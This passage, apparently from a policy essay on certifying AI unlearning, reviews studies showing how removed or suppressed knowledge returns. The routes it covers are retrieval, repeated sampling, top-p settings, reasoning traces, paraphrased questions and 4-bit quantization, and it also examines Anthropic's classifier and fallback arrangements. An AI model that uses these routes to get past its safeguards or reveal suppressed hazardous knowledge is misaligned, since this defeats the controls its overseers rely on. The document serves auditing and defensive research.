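A second experiment had more mixed results. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 200 invented authors so that no real website could contain the answers. They used three methods to make each of two models forget ten of these authors, then added a memory (a store of notes that the software inserts into later inputs), a search tool, or both. The memory raised scores on the forgotten authors in five of the six cases. Search lowered the average score from 29.7 to 12.9.

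The fall doesn't mean that search helped the models forget, because the tool apparently made them worse at everything. Scores on the authors they were supposed to remember also halved, from 34.9 to 17.3, and one of the two models returned a blank answer to between a quarter and more than half of the questions. The rise with memory is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues think memory restored forgotten answers, but according to a note beside their main diagram, neither the memory nor the search files held any record of the forgotten authors. If the note is right, the memory can't have supplied the facts, and the gain may have another cause, such as notes about other authors helping the model phrase its replies like the reference answers. Auditors should therefore include control questions about material the model is supposed to remember. Otherwise, a service that can't answer because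 its search tool is broken will pass the certificate and then become more dangerous when someone repairs the tool.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download in 2025, and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had kept the full amount of that biology data. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so filtering of this strength evidently didn't produce the ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues achieved.

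Wallace and colleagues then asked how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. They trained it further with a web browser because earlier OpenAI work, including on its deep research product, had found that browsing "substantially improves" scores on biology risk tests. Most of the gain came from the browser and from training the model not to refuse. They also changed the weights, so the result doesn't isolate what a browser adds to a fixed model.

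On one test of laboratory protocols, they blocked certain websites so that models couldn't look up the answers. That is sensible for measuring a model's ability, but a test for certifying the whole service would need to leave those sites open, because they won't be blocked for users.

### Search also makes refusals rarer

Retrieval can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, as well as more knowledgeable. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models two sets of harmful requests, without retrieval, with Wikipedia, and with the open web through two different agents. In all 30 combinations of model, retrieval tool and request set, the model refused less often than it did without retrieval. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, refused 96 per cent of one set without retrieval, 68 per cent with Wikipedia, and 55 or 82 per cent with the web, depending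 on the agent.

Yu and colleagues describe the decline as steady from no retrieval to Wikipedia to the web. Their figures for harmful requests support the first step better than the second, because several models refused as often with the web as with Wikipedia. They also conclude that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than models stripped of their safety training. That was true in some of their bias tests, but the stripped models always refused the fewest harmful requests.

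Refusals matter to a certificate because many services rely on them as a second safeguard, and retrieval can weaken them while also supplying the removed facts. Filtering dangerous pages out of the search results might not restore the refusals. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that even safety-oriented web pages raised compliance with harmful requests by 25 per cent on average, compared with no retrieval. That figure measures compliance, not how much removed knowledge came back.

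### If the web already has it

O'Brien and colleagues raise the main objection to this line of evidence in a footnote. If a search tool can find the harmful information, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model probably gives them little uplift (how much better someone does with the AI than with what they would have had anyway). On this view, a filtered model that reads out a web page hasn't restored dangerous knowledge in any sense that should worry a regulator.

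The best test of the objection so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus. One group of 76 had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

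Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. That difference is well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

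So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success somewhat, had no effect or increased it a lot.

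Taken at face value, the trial supports the footnote. None of these models had been chosen for missing knowledge, so if they added little to the web, a filtered model with search would presumably add no more. But the same reasoning undermines the case for removal. If a model with all its knowledge gives a novice no more than the web does, removing that knowledge protects against very little. A developer can't easily argue, about the same facts, that search is harmless because the web has everything and that filtering is an important safeguard. The two claims are compatible only for knowledge that was in the training data but is hard to find online, since search doesn't bring that knowledge back after removal.

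Results on computer-based tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The internet-only novices had up to 13 hours and still did far worse, so a fact being online doesn't mean a novice can find, recognise and use it. The comparison doesn't separate what the models remembered from what they could read or reason out, and a filtered model with search could still read and reason.

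Neither study gave anyone a model with its knowledge removed, so neither makes the comparison needed to support the objection. Hong's trial is also weak evidence about current models. GPT-5 reached the participants on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older systems. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Faulty advice from the models partly held participants back, and later models may not give it. Participants also struggled with manual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and better text may help less with those.

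### Whole documents and borrowed skills

A search tool usually gives the model selected passages. A longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets a user supply whole documents. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to retrain their models average roughly 6,000 tokens each, so a million-token window, which several commercial services offer, could hold about 160 of them.

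This route differs from search because the user chooses what to upload, whereas the operator can switch off search or restrict its index. The footnote's objection also changes. Someone who uploads a paper already has it, so the model gives them no new access, but it can explain the parts they don't understand or connect one paper to another. Tests that use only an abstract-length passage don't measure this help. The open-book questions from *Deep Ignorance* needed one paragraph each, and a filtered model might do much worse when the answer depends on background that the filter removed and that the uploaded papers assume readers know. But it might also learn that background from the other 159 papers.

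With code tools, the model writes a program, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. Specialist tools work similarly, except that an expert has already written the program. They may return no hazardous fact, but they do work that the model would do badly by itself.

In Hong's trial, the AI group struggled most visibly with assembling DNA, where the models had to analyse genetic sequences and often got them wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer of these errors. An operator who added one might remove an obstacle that stopped novices in the trial, without adding any facts to the model itself.

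Computer security is an even clearer case. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for hacking exercises, with known solutions blocked, it didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from problems such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up too early. Models have improved greatly at long tasks since 2025, and they could have done so without learning any forbidden facts.

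Wallace and colleagues introduced a test of skill for which biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that can't be found online. For each of the 52 protocols in the final set, they described how the experiment turned out when someone got a step wrong, and the model had to find the mistake. Neither a search engine nor a list of facts answers such questions directly. WMDP asks about facts, so connecting a sequence-analysis tool to a filtered model would not change its closed-book WMDP score.

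## Can different settings draw more out of the same weights?

Search tools and uploaded documents give the model new text. An operator can also get different answers from the same weights without adding any text about virology, by collecting more answers to each question, turning a reasoning mode on or off, rewriting the system prompt, or running the weights at lower numerical precision. If one of these changes leads the model to give a protocol that it couldn't give in an auditor's test, then either the weights already held the protocol or the model worked it out from other things it knew. Someone who reads a certificate that the model lacks this knowledge wouldn't expect either.

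This makes settings a more direct threat to a weights certificate than search is. The claim about a filtered model's weights is still true when the model reads out a web page, but if an unlearned model gives the same information because someone changed a setting, the claim was probably false when the auditor signed it. The model may have guessed, though, so the auditor still needs the comparison with a never-trained model.

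### Asking the same question many times

A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that 1 per cent of an unlearned model's answers to some question contain the forbidden fact, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance that none of k answers contains it is 0.99^k, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^k

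If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fact, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent for ten answers, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. An auditor who asks once will almost certainly miss a fact that a user who asks 100 times will probably get.

The calculation needs the leak rate for each question, not just an average over many questions. Suppose model A always leaks on one question in a hundred and never on the rest, while model B leaks 1 per cent of the time on every question. Both have the same average rate, but after 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, A has revealed one fact and B has revealed about 63.

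Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that tests of unlearning almost always use greedy decoding, in which the model takes the likeliest word at every step and so gives one fixed answer. Real services mostly let some chance in. They propose a measure that allows for this. If S_j is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the jth answer reveals, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

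which is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. They estimated it from 200 answers to each question.

Their fullest results come from a small Llama model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 20 of them. The figures below are the percentage of questions about those 20 for which an automated check marked at least one answer right. GradDiff, NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the one that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose.

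| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods provide only limited forgetting. The second row complicates this, because a model that was never trained on the 20 authors still got 62 per cent of the questions right at least once in 128 attempts. Presumably many of the answers are guessable, or the automated check is lenient. For example, in the paper's separate test on news articles, one question was which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never trained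 on the article gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, probably because a new route number is likely to be close to the old one.

GradDiff and NPO leave behind some knowledge that the never-trained model lacks, and repeated sampling makes it easier to detect. GradDiff's model scores 9 points above the never-trained one with a single answer and 21 points above it with 128. Under the removal definition, the single-answer scores imply an ε of at least 0.43. At 128 answers, the never-trained model fails on 37.8 per cent of questions and GradDiff's on 16.5 per cent, which raises the minimum to 0.83 if the scores hold up over repeated training runs. The weights and their true ε are the same in both cases, but the larger sample gives a better estimate.

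The never-trained model also reaches about 60 per cent, so LoUK's rise from 5 to 60 per cent is much less serious than it looks. LoUK's score for a single answer is oddly low. It is right 5 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for the never-trained model, which means it is avoiding the right answers.

RULE takes this further. It repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, picks out those that reveal a fact it is supposed to forget, and trains the model against them as well. The resulting model almost never gives the right answer, even by luck. This does not meet the standard definition of unlearning, but a regulator worried about weapons would probably prefer it. The near absence of right answers also suggests that RULE suppresses them, so its low leakage doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

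### Settings for chance, and what a clean test proves

Operators control the role of chance mainly through two settings, temperature and top-p. Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to choose less probable words. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely words that together reach a given share of the probability. With top-p at 0.2, the most likely word is the only candidate whenever its probability is above 20 per cent, so the model behaves almost as it does under greedy decoding.

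On the invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p mattered more than temperature. As more answers were sampled, leakage stayed nearly flat with a high temperature and a low top-p, but rose with a low temperature and a high top-p. They suggest this happens because unlearning often makes only the first word of the forbidden answer unlikely. A low top-p excludes that word, but with a high top-p the model can sample it by chance and then complete the rest with high confidence.

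An operator who raised top-p to make a chatbot's prose more varied could therefore expose knowledge that an auditor had tested for and not found, and would have no reason to suspect that the change affected safety.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. With RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, very little leaked when both settings were low, but leakage rose clearly with the number of answers when both were high. Multiple-choice scores alone can't establish this, because a model that picks at random among four options will be right at least once in eight attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also removed the options and had another AI model judge the free-form answers, and they found the same pattern. With NPO, nothing leaked however often they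 asked, but that model had mostly stopped functioning on the subject. It wrote gibberish, and when they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that more than 90 per cent of the time. For WMDP, they had no comparison model that had never been trained on the material, so the rise under RMU may include some guessing.

A model may still leak a fact even if a test finds no leaks. Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers to a question and none contains the forbidden fact. If the true rate were 1.5 per cent, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a user who asked 100 times would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting the fact. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent, the auditor needs 299 answers without the fact, for each question and combination of settings.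 A certificate that covers repeated use would have to state how many attempts it allows for.

A reasonable objection to counting leaks this way is that a user who collects 128 answers still has to know which one is right. Someone who could recognise the correct step of a protocol among 127 wrong ones might not need the model. The objection is strong when the right answer appears once among many different wrong ones, as it would if the model were guessing. It is weaker when the right answer recurs while the wrong ones vary, because the user can then pick the most common answer. It hardly applies when wrong answers are easy to detect, for example when the answer is code that either runs or doesn't.

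### Reasoning modes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Operators can often turn this off or limit its length, and services differ in whether they show users the trace. Most unlearning methods were designed for models that answer straight away, and most tests check only the final answer.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning). They asked the models the WMDP questions and used an OpenAI model to judge each reasoning trace. A trace counted as revealing if it added relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed towards the right one. R²MU in the table is their own method.

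| Model | Right final answers (%) | Revealing traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, before unlearning | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| The same, after RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| The same, after R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion weights, before unlearning | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| The same, after RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| The same, after R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 |

After RMU, final-answer accuracy was not far above the 25 per cent guessing rate, which an auditor might accept. But nearly a fifth of the smaller model's traces and nearly a third of the larger one's still contained something useful. Some of this may be ordinary biology that a model never trained on the removed material would also have written, since ruling out a silly option doesn't take expert knowledge. There was no such model to compare against. Even so, a service that displays the trace would give users information that the final answer leaves out.

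R²MU extends RMU to the model's reasoning. It splits each hazardous text into segments, prompts the model to reason about each one, and pushes the activations for that reasoning in a random direction. To protect the model's general ability, it also keeps the activations close to the original ones on a set of worked mathematics problems. Without this second part, the smaller model's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 53 per cent to zero.

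The 1 per cent and 0 per cent in the last column need care because a trace passed if it was irrelevant to the question, so one that made no sense would also pass. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that after unlearning, apparently with R²MU, the reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100 per cent of questions about forgotten material, and the model often failed to produce a complete and coherent trace. A model in that state is hard to misuse on the forgotten subject, but it isn't like a model that never learned it. Wang and colleagues note that R²MU has no formal guarantee and that they didn't test it against attackers.

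Switching the reasoning off doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues did this by starting each reply with an empty trace, the share of revealing outputs from the smaller model under RMU fell only from 19.7 to 18.9 per cent. In some cases it makes things worse. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added realistic reasoning traces to the invented-author questions, trained an 8-billion-weight reasoning model on them, and then used several methods to make it forget some of the authors. They tested each version with normal reasoning, with an empty trace, and with a trace containing only a short remark that the question needed little thought.

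One version learned to say "I don't know" in both the reasoning trace and the answer. After four passes through the training data, it seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but it still gave many of the forgotten answers in the other two modes. Perhaps the training had mostly taught the model to write "I don't know" where reasoning begins, a point it never reaches when it skips the reasoning. An auditor who tested only the normal mode would have passed this model, even though it would leak answers once an operator switched to the faster, cheaper mode.

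Another version failed in the opposite way, learning to say "I don't know" only in its final answer. When it had to forget 1 per cent of the data, Yoon and colleagues scored its answers at 0.92 and its reasoning at 0.08, on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting. Anyone reading the reasoning trace would still have found nearly all the information the model was meant to forget.

These experiments used small models, and the invented authors make easy test material because each fact stands alone. Yoon and colleagues shortened the reasoning but didn't lengthen it, so their results don't show whether a model with more time could work out a removed fact from permitted ones, as in the tiger example. *CiPO* (2026) notes that few unlearning methods exist specifically for reasoning models. Until more exist, an auditor would have to test a reasoning model with its reasoning on, shortened and off,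 and read the traces even where the service hides them, since the operator could start showing them at any time.

### System prompts and the wording of questions

The clearest recent figures on system prompts come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted how often the reply didn't help with the harm. It ran the test once through the programming interface with no system prompt, and once in its consumer product, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of the system prompt ordinary users get. Neither test included the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

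The share of harmless replies was 94.67 per cent without a system prompt and 99.53 per cent with it. The model therefore helped with about one harmful request in 19 without the prompt and one in 210 with it. The difference was larger in long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered towards something harmful. With the prompt, the share of conversations that the model handled appropriately rose from 60 to 94 per cent on suicide and self-harm, and from 84 to 100 per cent on child safety. Anthropic also reports an improvement in conversations about biological weapons, where the model without a system prompt had done worse than its predecessor.

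The prompt caused ordinary users little inconvenience. The model refused 0.34 per cent of harmless requests with it and none without it.

These figures measure what the model would do, not what it knew. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a paragraph of instructions doesn't remove that ability. Anthropic also deliberately graded the replies strictly. Many of the failures concerned illegal drugs, and some were replies that discouraged use but included too much practical detail.

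How easily the prompt can change matters more for a certificate. Shortly before launch, reviewers noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, and Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai prompt to discourage this, without changing the weights. Developers who build products on the same model write their own prompts, and Anthropic can only encourage them to include similar safeguards. A claim about how the model behaves on claude.ai therefore doesn't carry over to those products, even though they use the same weights.

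A system prompt that makes a model more careful can't add hazardous knowledge, and removing it can only restore the model's default answers. Rewording the question can draw out more. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked about each fact in different ways. For example, they asked directly how many seconds after lift-off the Challenger broke apart, and indirectly, without the name, how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. They counted a fact as forgotten only if no paraphrase of the question drew it out.

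After RMU training on direct questions alone, Peleg and colleagues recovered 4 per cent of the facts by asking direct questions, and 80 per cent when they asked the indirect ones as well. Training on a wider range of questions fixed most of the other methods, but 68 per cent of the facts could still be recovered with RMU. Their own method, which teaches the model to refuse properly, reduced recovery to zero with either kind of training.

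They also asked the questions in reverse, giving the 73 seconds and asking which shuttle it was, which recovered every fact from the RMU model. Reverse questions are less worrying for hazardous knowledge because the asker must already know half of the answer, which the indirect questions don't require. The experiment changed only the questions, but some services rewrite a user's question before the model sees it, which could turn a question the unlearned model fails into one it answers. Users who word requests to get around a model's training exploit the same weakness.

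### Running the weights at lower precision

Developers commonly store each weight with 16 bits, and operators often compress the model by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten knowledge when rounded to 4 bits, while those rounded to 8 bits behaved much like the unrounded ones. This failure was already known when *Forgetting That Sticks* reported it in 2026.

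The 2024 paper's explanation is that 8-bit rounding is more sensitive than 4-bit rounding to small changes in the weights, and unlearning usually makes small changes so as not to damage the rest of the model. As a simplified example, suppose the weights lie between 0 and 1.5. Four bits allow 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart, and eight bits allow 256, about 0.006 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, 4-bit rounding turns both numbers into 0.5 and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become about 0.518 and 0.541, and most of the change survives. When 4-bit rounding removes such changes across billions of weights, the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original, with the forgotten knowledge back in place.

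Compression also makes the model perform worse, which limits the problem somewhat. In the same paper, 4-bit rounding lowered the original model's score on news articles it was meant to remember from 55.2 to 48.2. The paper left out 2-bit copies because they perform so much worse. But a 4-bit copy is still useful, and people who run models on their own computers often choose one because larger copies don't fit in memory.

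A model never trained on the removed knowledge should gain nothing from rounding, so auditors can test for suppression with little compute by compressing the model and checking whether the knowledge returns. Passing this test doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. *Forgetting That Sticks* and similar work aim to make unlearning survive rounding, and a model that passes may still contain the knowledge, suppressed in a way that rounding doesn't undo.

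A compressed copy has a different fingerprint from the original, so a weights certificate doesn't cover it, but a user who downloads a 4-bit copy under the original model's name will probably assume that it does. A matching fingerprint can also mislead, because some serving software rounds the weights in memory as it loads a full-precision file. The file on disk still matches the certificate, but the model that answers users runs on weights that no auditor tested.

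A weights certificate could deal with this by naming the precision at which its claim holds. To also cover compressed copies, the certifier could test each one and list its fingerprint and rounding method. Copies rounded by another method would fall outside the certificate until someone tested them, because two 4-bit methods can produce different numbers.

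## What changes when the input and output classifiers are swapped?

Prompts, settings and rounding change how the main model runs. An operator can instead change only the classifiers, which screen incoming questions and outgoing answers. The best public example is Anthropic, which has offered the same model under two names since June 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable, whose classifiers keep it from answering most requests about advanced biology or hacking. Only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos, which has looser classifiers for their field.

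Nobody has certified either version as lacking hazardous knowledge. Fable 5 has classifiers because without them, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Comparing the two versions shows how much an operator can change what people get from one set of weights, but it can't show the effects of unlearning.

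### One model under two names

At the June launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. The same weights would then serve three groups with different safeguards.

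The rules greatly affect performance on hacking tasks. Fable 5 made no progress on these tasks when Anthropic ran it in a mode that blocked flagged responses, although nobody tried to get around the classifiers in those tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. An auditor who had only the first result might conclude that the model knew nothing about hacking.

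In ordinary use, Fable and Mythos are hard to tell apart. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never set off a fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The gaps in benchmark scores are also small. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 55.8 per cent on a programming test and Mythos 5.1 a score of 60.9. On a scientific computing test, Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 74.6 and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The size of a gap depends on how many tasks in the test set off the classifiers, so a small gap doesn't mean that the classifiers do little about dangerous requests.

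One of Anthropic's biology tests gives an idea of what the classifiers are holding back. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. They couldn't have memorised the results for the test candidates or looked them up, because the company Dyno Therapeutics hadn't published them. It's hard to say which documents a developer would have to delete to remove an ability like this. Fable 5 has it too, because its weights are the same, but at launch most biology requests never reached those weights.

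Access can also disappear. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models after launch, and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

### How a question ends up with another model

The June classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic preferred this to a refusal because Opus 4.8 can still help with most of what people ask. The company promised to tell users whenever the switch happened.

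When a classifier flags a request, the response depends on how the customer reaches the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about outside tests of Fable 5, explains that Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the programming interface, which other companies use to build products on the model, the same flag produced a refusal unless the customer had turned on a fallback. With version 5.2, these customers must still configure the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The student who asked how laboratories rebuild a virus could therefore get an answer from an Opus model on claude.ai and a refusal in another company's app, though both run on the same weights and classifiers.

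In June, Anthropic also required 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. This weakens the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, which assumed no monitoring. An operator with records may notice an account that asks about the same virus 300 times. Since September, however, eligible business customers have been able to use Fable with no retention while Anthropic finishes a system that stores the records on the customer's side. A certificate that relied on this monitoring would have to specify which customers it covers.

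### The August rewrite

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise classifier. This sent many harmless questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the blocking became a running joke, with one observer complaining that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

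On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Before that, it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what content to allow or block, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research (work that could help make either a medicine or a weapon).

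Anthropic's diagram of the change arranges biology questions from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use questions in between. A "safety margin" next to the dual-use questions contains questions that are very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. The update lets far more of these through. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback, so Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

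According to the published result, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across Anthropic's products. A month later, Anthropic described what seems to be the same figure more narrowly, as an 85 per cent fall in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions are almost equivalent if nearly all the early fallbacks were on harmless requests, which is plausible given how broad the June classifier was. But they measure different things, and neither measures how many dangerous requests now get through.

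For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests in some period, 20 of them dangerous, and that the new one flags 1,500. If the 1,500 include all 20, the update made nothing worse. If they include only 10, half of the dangerous requests now reach the stronger model. Fallbacks fall by 85 per cent either way, so a certifier would need to know the share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses. The certifier could put an upper bound on that share, as with sampled answers, by testing the classifier on several hundred dangerous requests. But the bound would hold only for requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will try to write different ones.

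Anthropic has since loosened the screening again. In early testing, it recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most biology research tasks remain blocked, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the August and November figures measured the same thing, biology blocks would now be at about 9 per cent of their June level (0.15 × 0.6), but the figures may not be comparable, because the tests covered different products at different times and the model had changed.

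A new model version doesn't always come with narrower blocks. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic gave the new model's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin, and also changed them to flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. An operator who kept an old classifier on a more capable model would make the service riskier without changing its declared screening.

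### Looser screening for approved scientists

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists the abilities Anthropic withholds from the public. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, all from US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it had expanded the program by November and was inviting organisations to apply. A parallel program serves cybersecurity teams.

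Participants still get a model with classifiers. The June plan was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers, but by September Anthropic was describing safeguards designed for professional research, with all other safeguards still in place. The program also covers models in the weaker Opus and Sonnet lines, so an approved biologist and a member of the public may get different answers even when both choose Opus.

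People with approval can do much more than people without it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 protein design software and asked it for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Finding one is the first step towards many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of its designs across 12 targets worked, where 10 to 15 per cent is typical. Fable, the model the public uses, hands over requests on some subjects, including molecular design, to an Opus model. Someone without approval who asks for the same help therefore gets it from the Opus model, under that model's own safeguards.

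This creates a problem for the sample service certificate, which promised that no user "under any type of account" could obtain the listed virology. That claim would be false by design for an approved virologist. The certifier could exclude approved accounts, but the claim would then depend on how well Anthropic checks applicants, which has nothing to do with AI. The certifier would also need to find every route to this kind of access. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity program can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. A list of approved organisations wouldn't include these customers, who reach the Mythos configuration for one purpose, through a product that limits what they can do with it.

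### The fallback has weights of its own

A certificate for Fable's weights wouldn't cover the Opus model that answers blocked biology questions, and Anthropic has already changed that model once. Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 at the June launch and to Opus 5 by the August update. Blocked cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8, so one service can have two fallback models at once.

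| When | Public model | Biology screening | Blocked biology goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Almost everything blocked | Opus 4.8 |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | August classifier kept | Opus 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer blocks than 5.1 | Opus 5 |

For a virology question that the classifier caught every time, the validity of a weights certificate for Fable 5 would not have depended on which model answered. Between June and August, a newer model began answering the question, but the certificate would have remained valid because Fable 5 stayed the same. Between August and November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice, which would have ended the certificate both times, even though the question went to Opus 5 throughout.

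Anthropic describes its fallbacks as less capable than Fable, which makes them a safeguard, but whether they are less capable depends on which versions are compared. On Anthropic's test of protein binder design, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 per cent and the newer Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6. If Anthropic updated the biology fallback to Opus 5.5, blocked questions would go to a model that did better on this test than the Mythos version Anthropic had restricted to approved users. Opus 5.5 in ordinary use has its own safeguards, so users wouldn't get all of that ability. A certificate would still have to name the fallback model and its classifiers, because "a less capable model" could mean something different a few months later.

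The problem is worse for a model whose developer really has removed some knowledge. Let *a* be the main model's chance of answering a question on the removed subject correctly, *b* the fallback's chance after any screening of its own, and *q* the share of such questions that the classifier flags. If the classifier is equally likely to flag questions that each model can and can't answer, a user gets a correct answer with probability

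P = (1 − q)·a + q·b

With invented numbers, the effect of a stricter classifier depends on which model knows more:

| Share of questions flagged | Main model 80%, fallback 40% | Main model 25%, fallback 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 32% |
| 90% | 44% | 56.5% |
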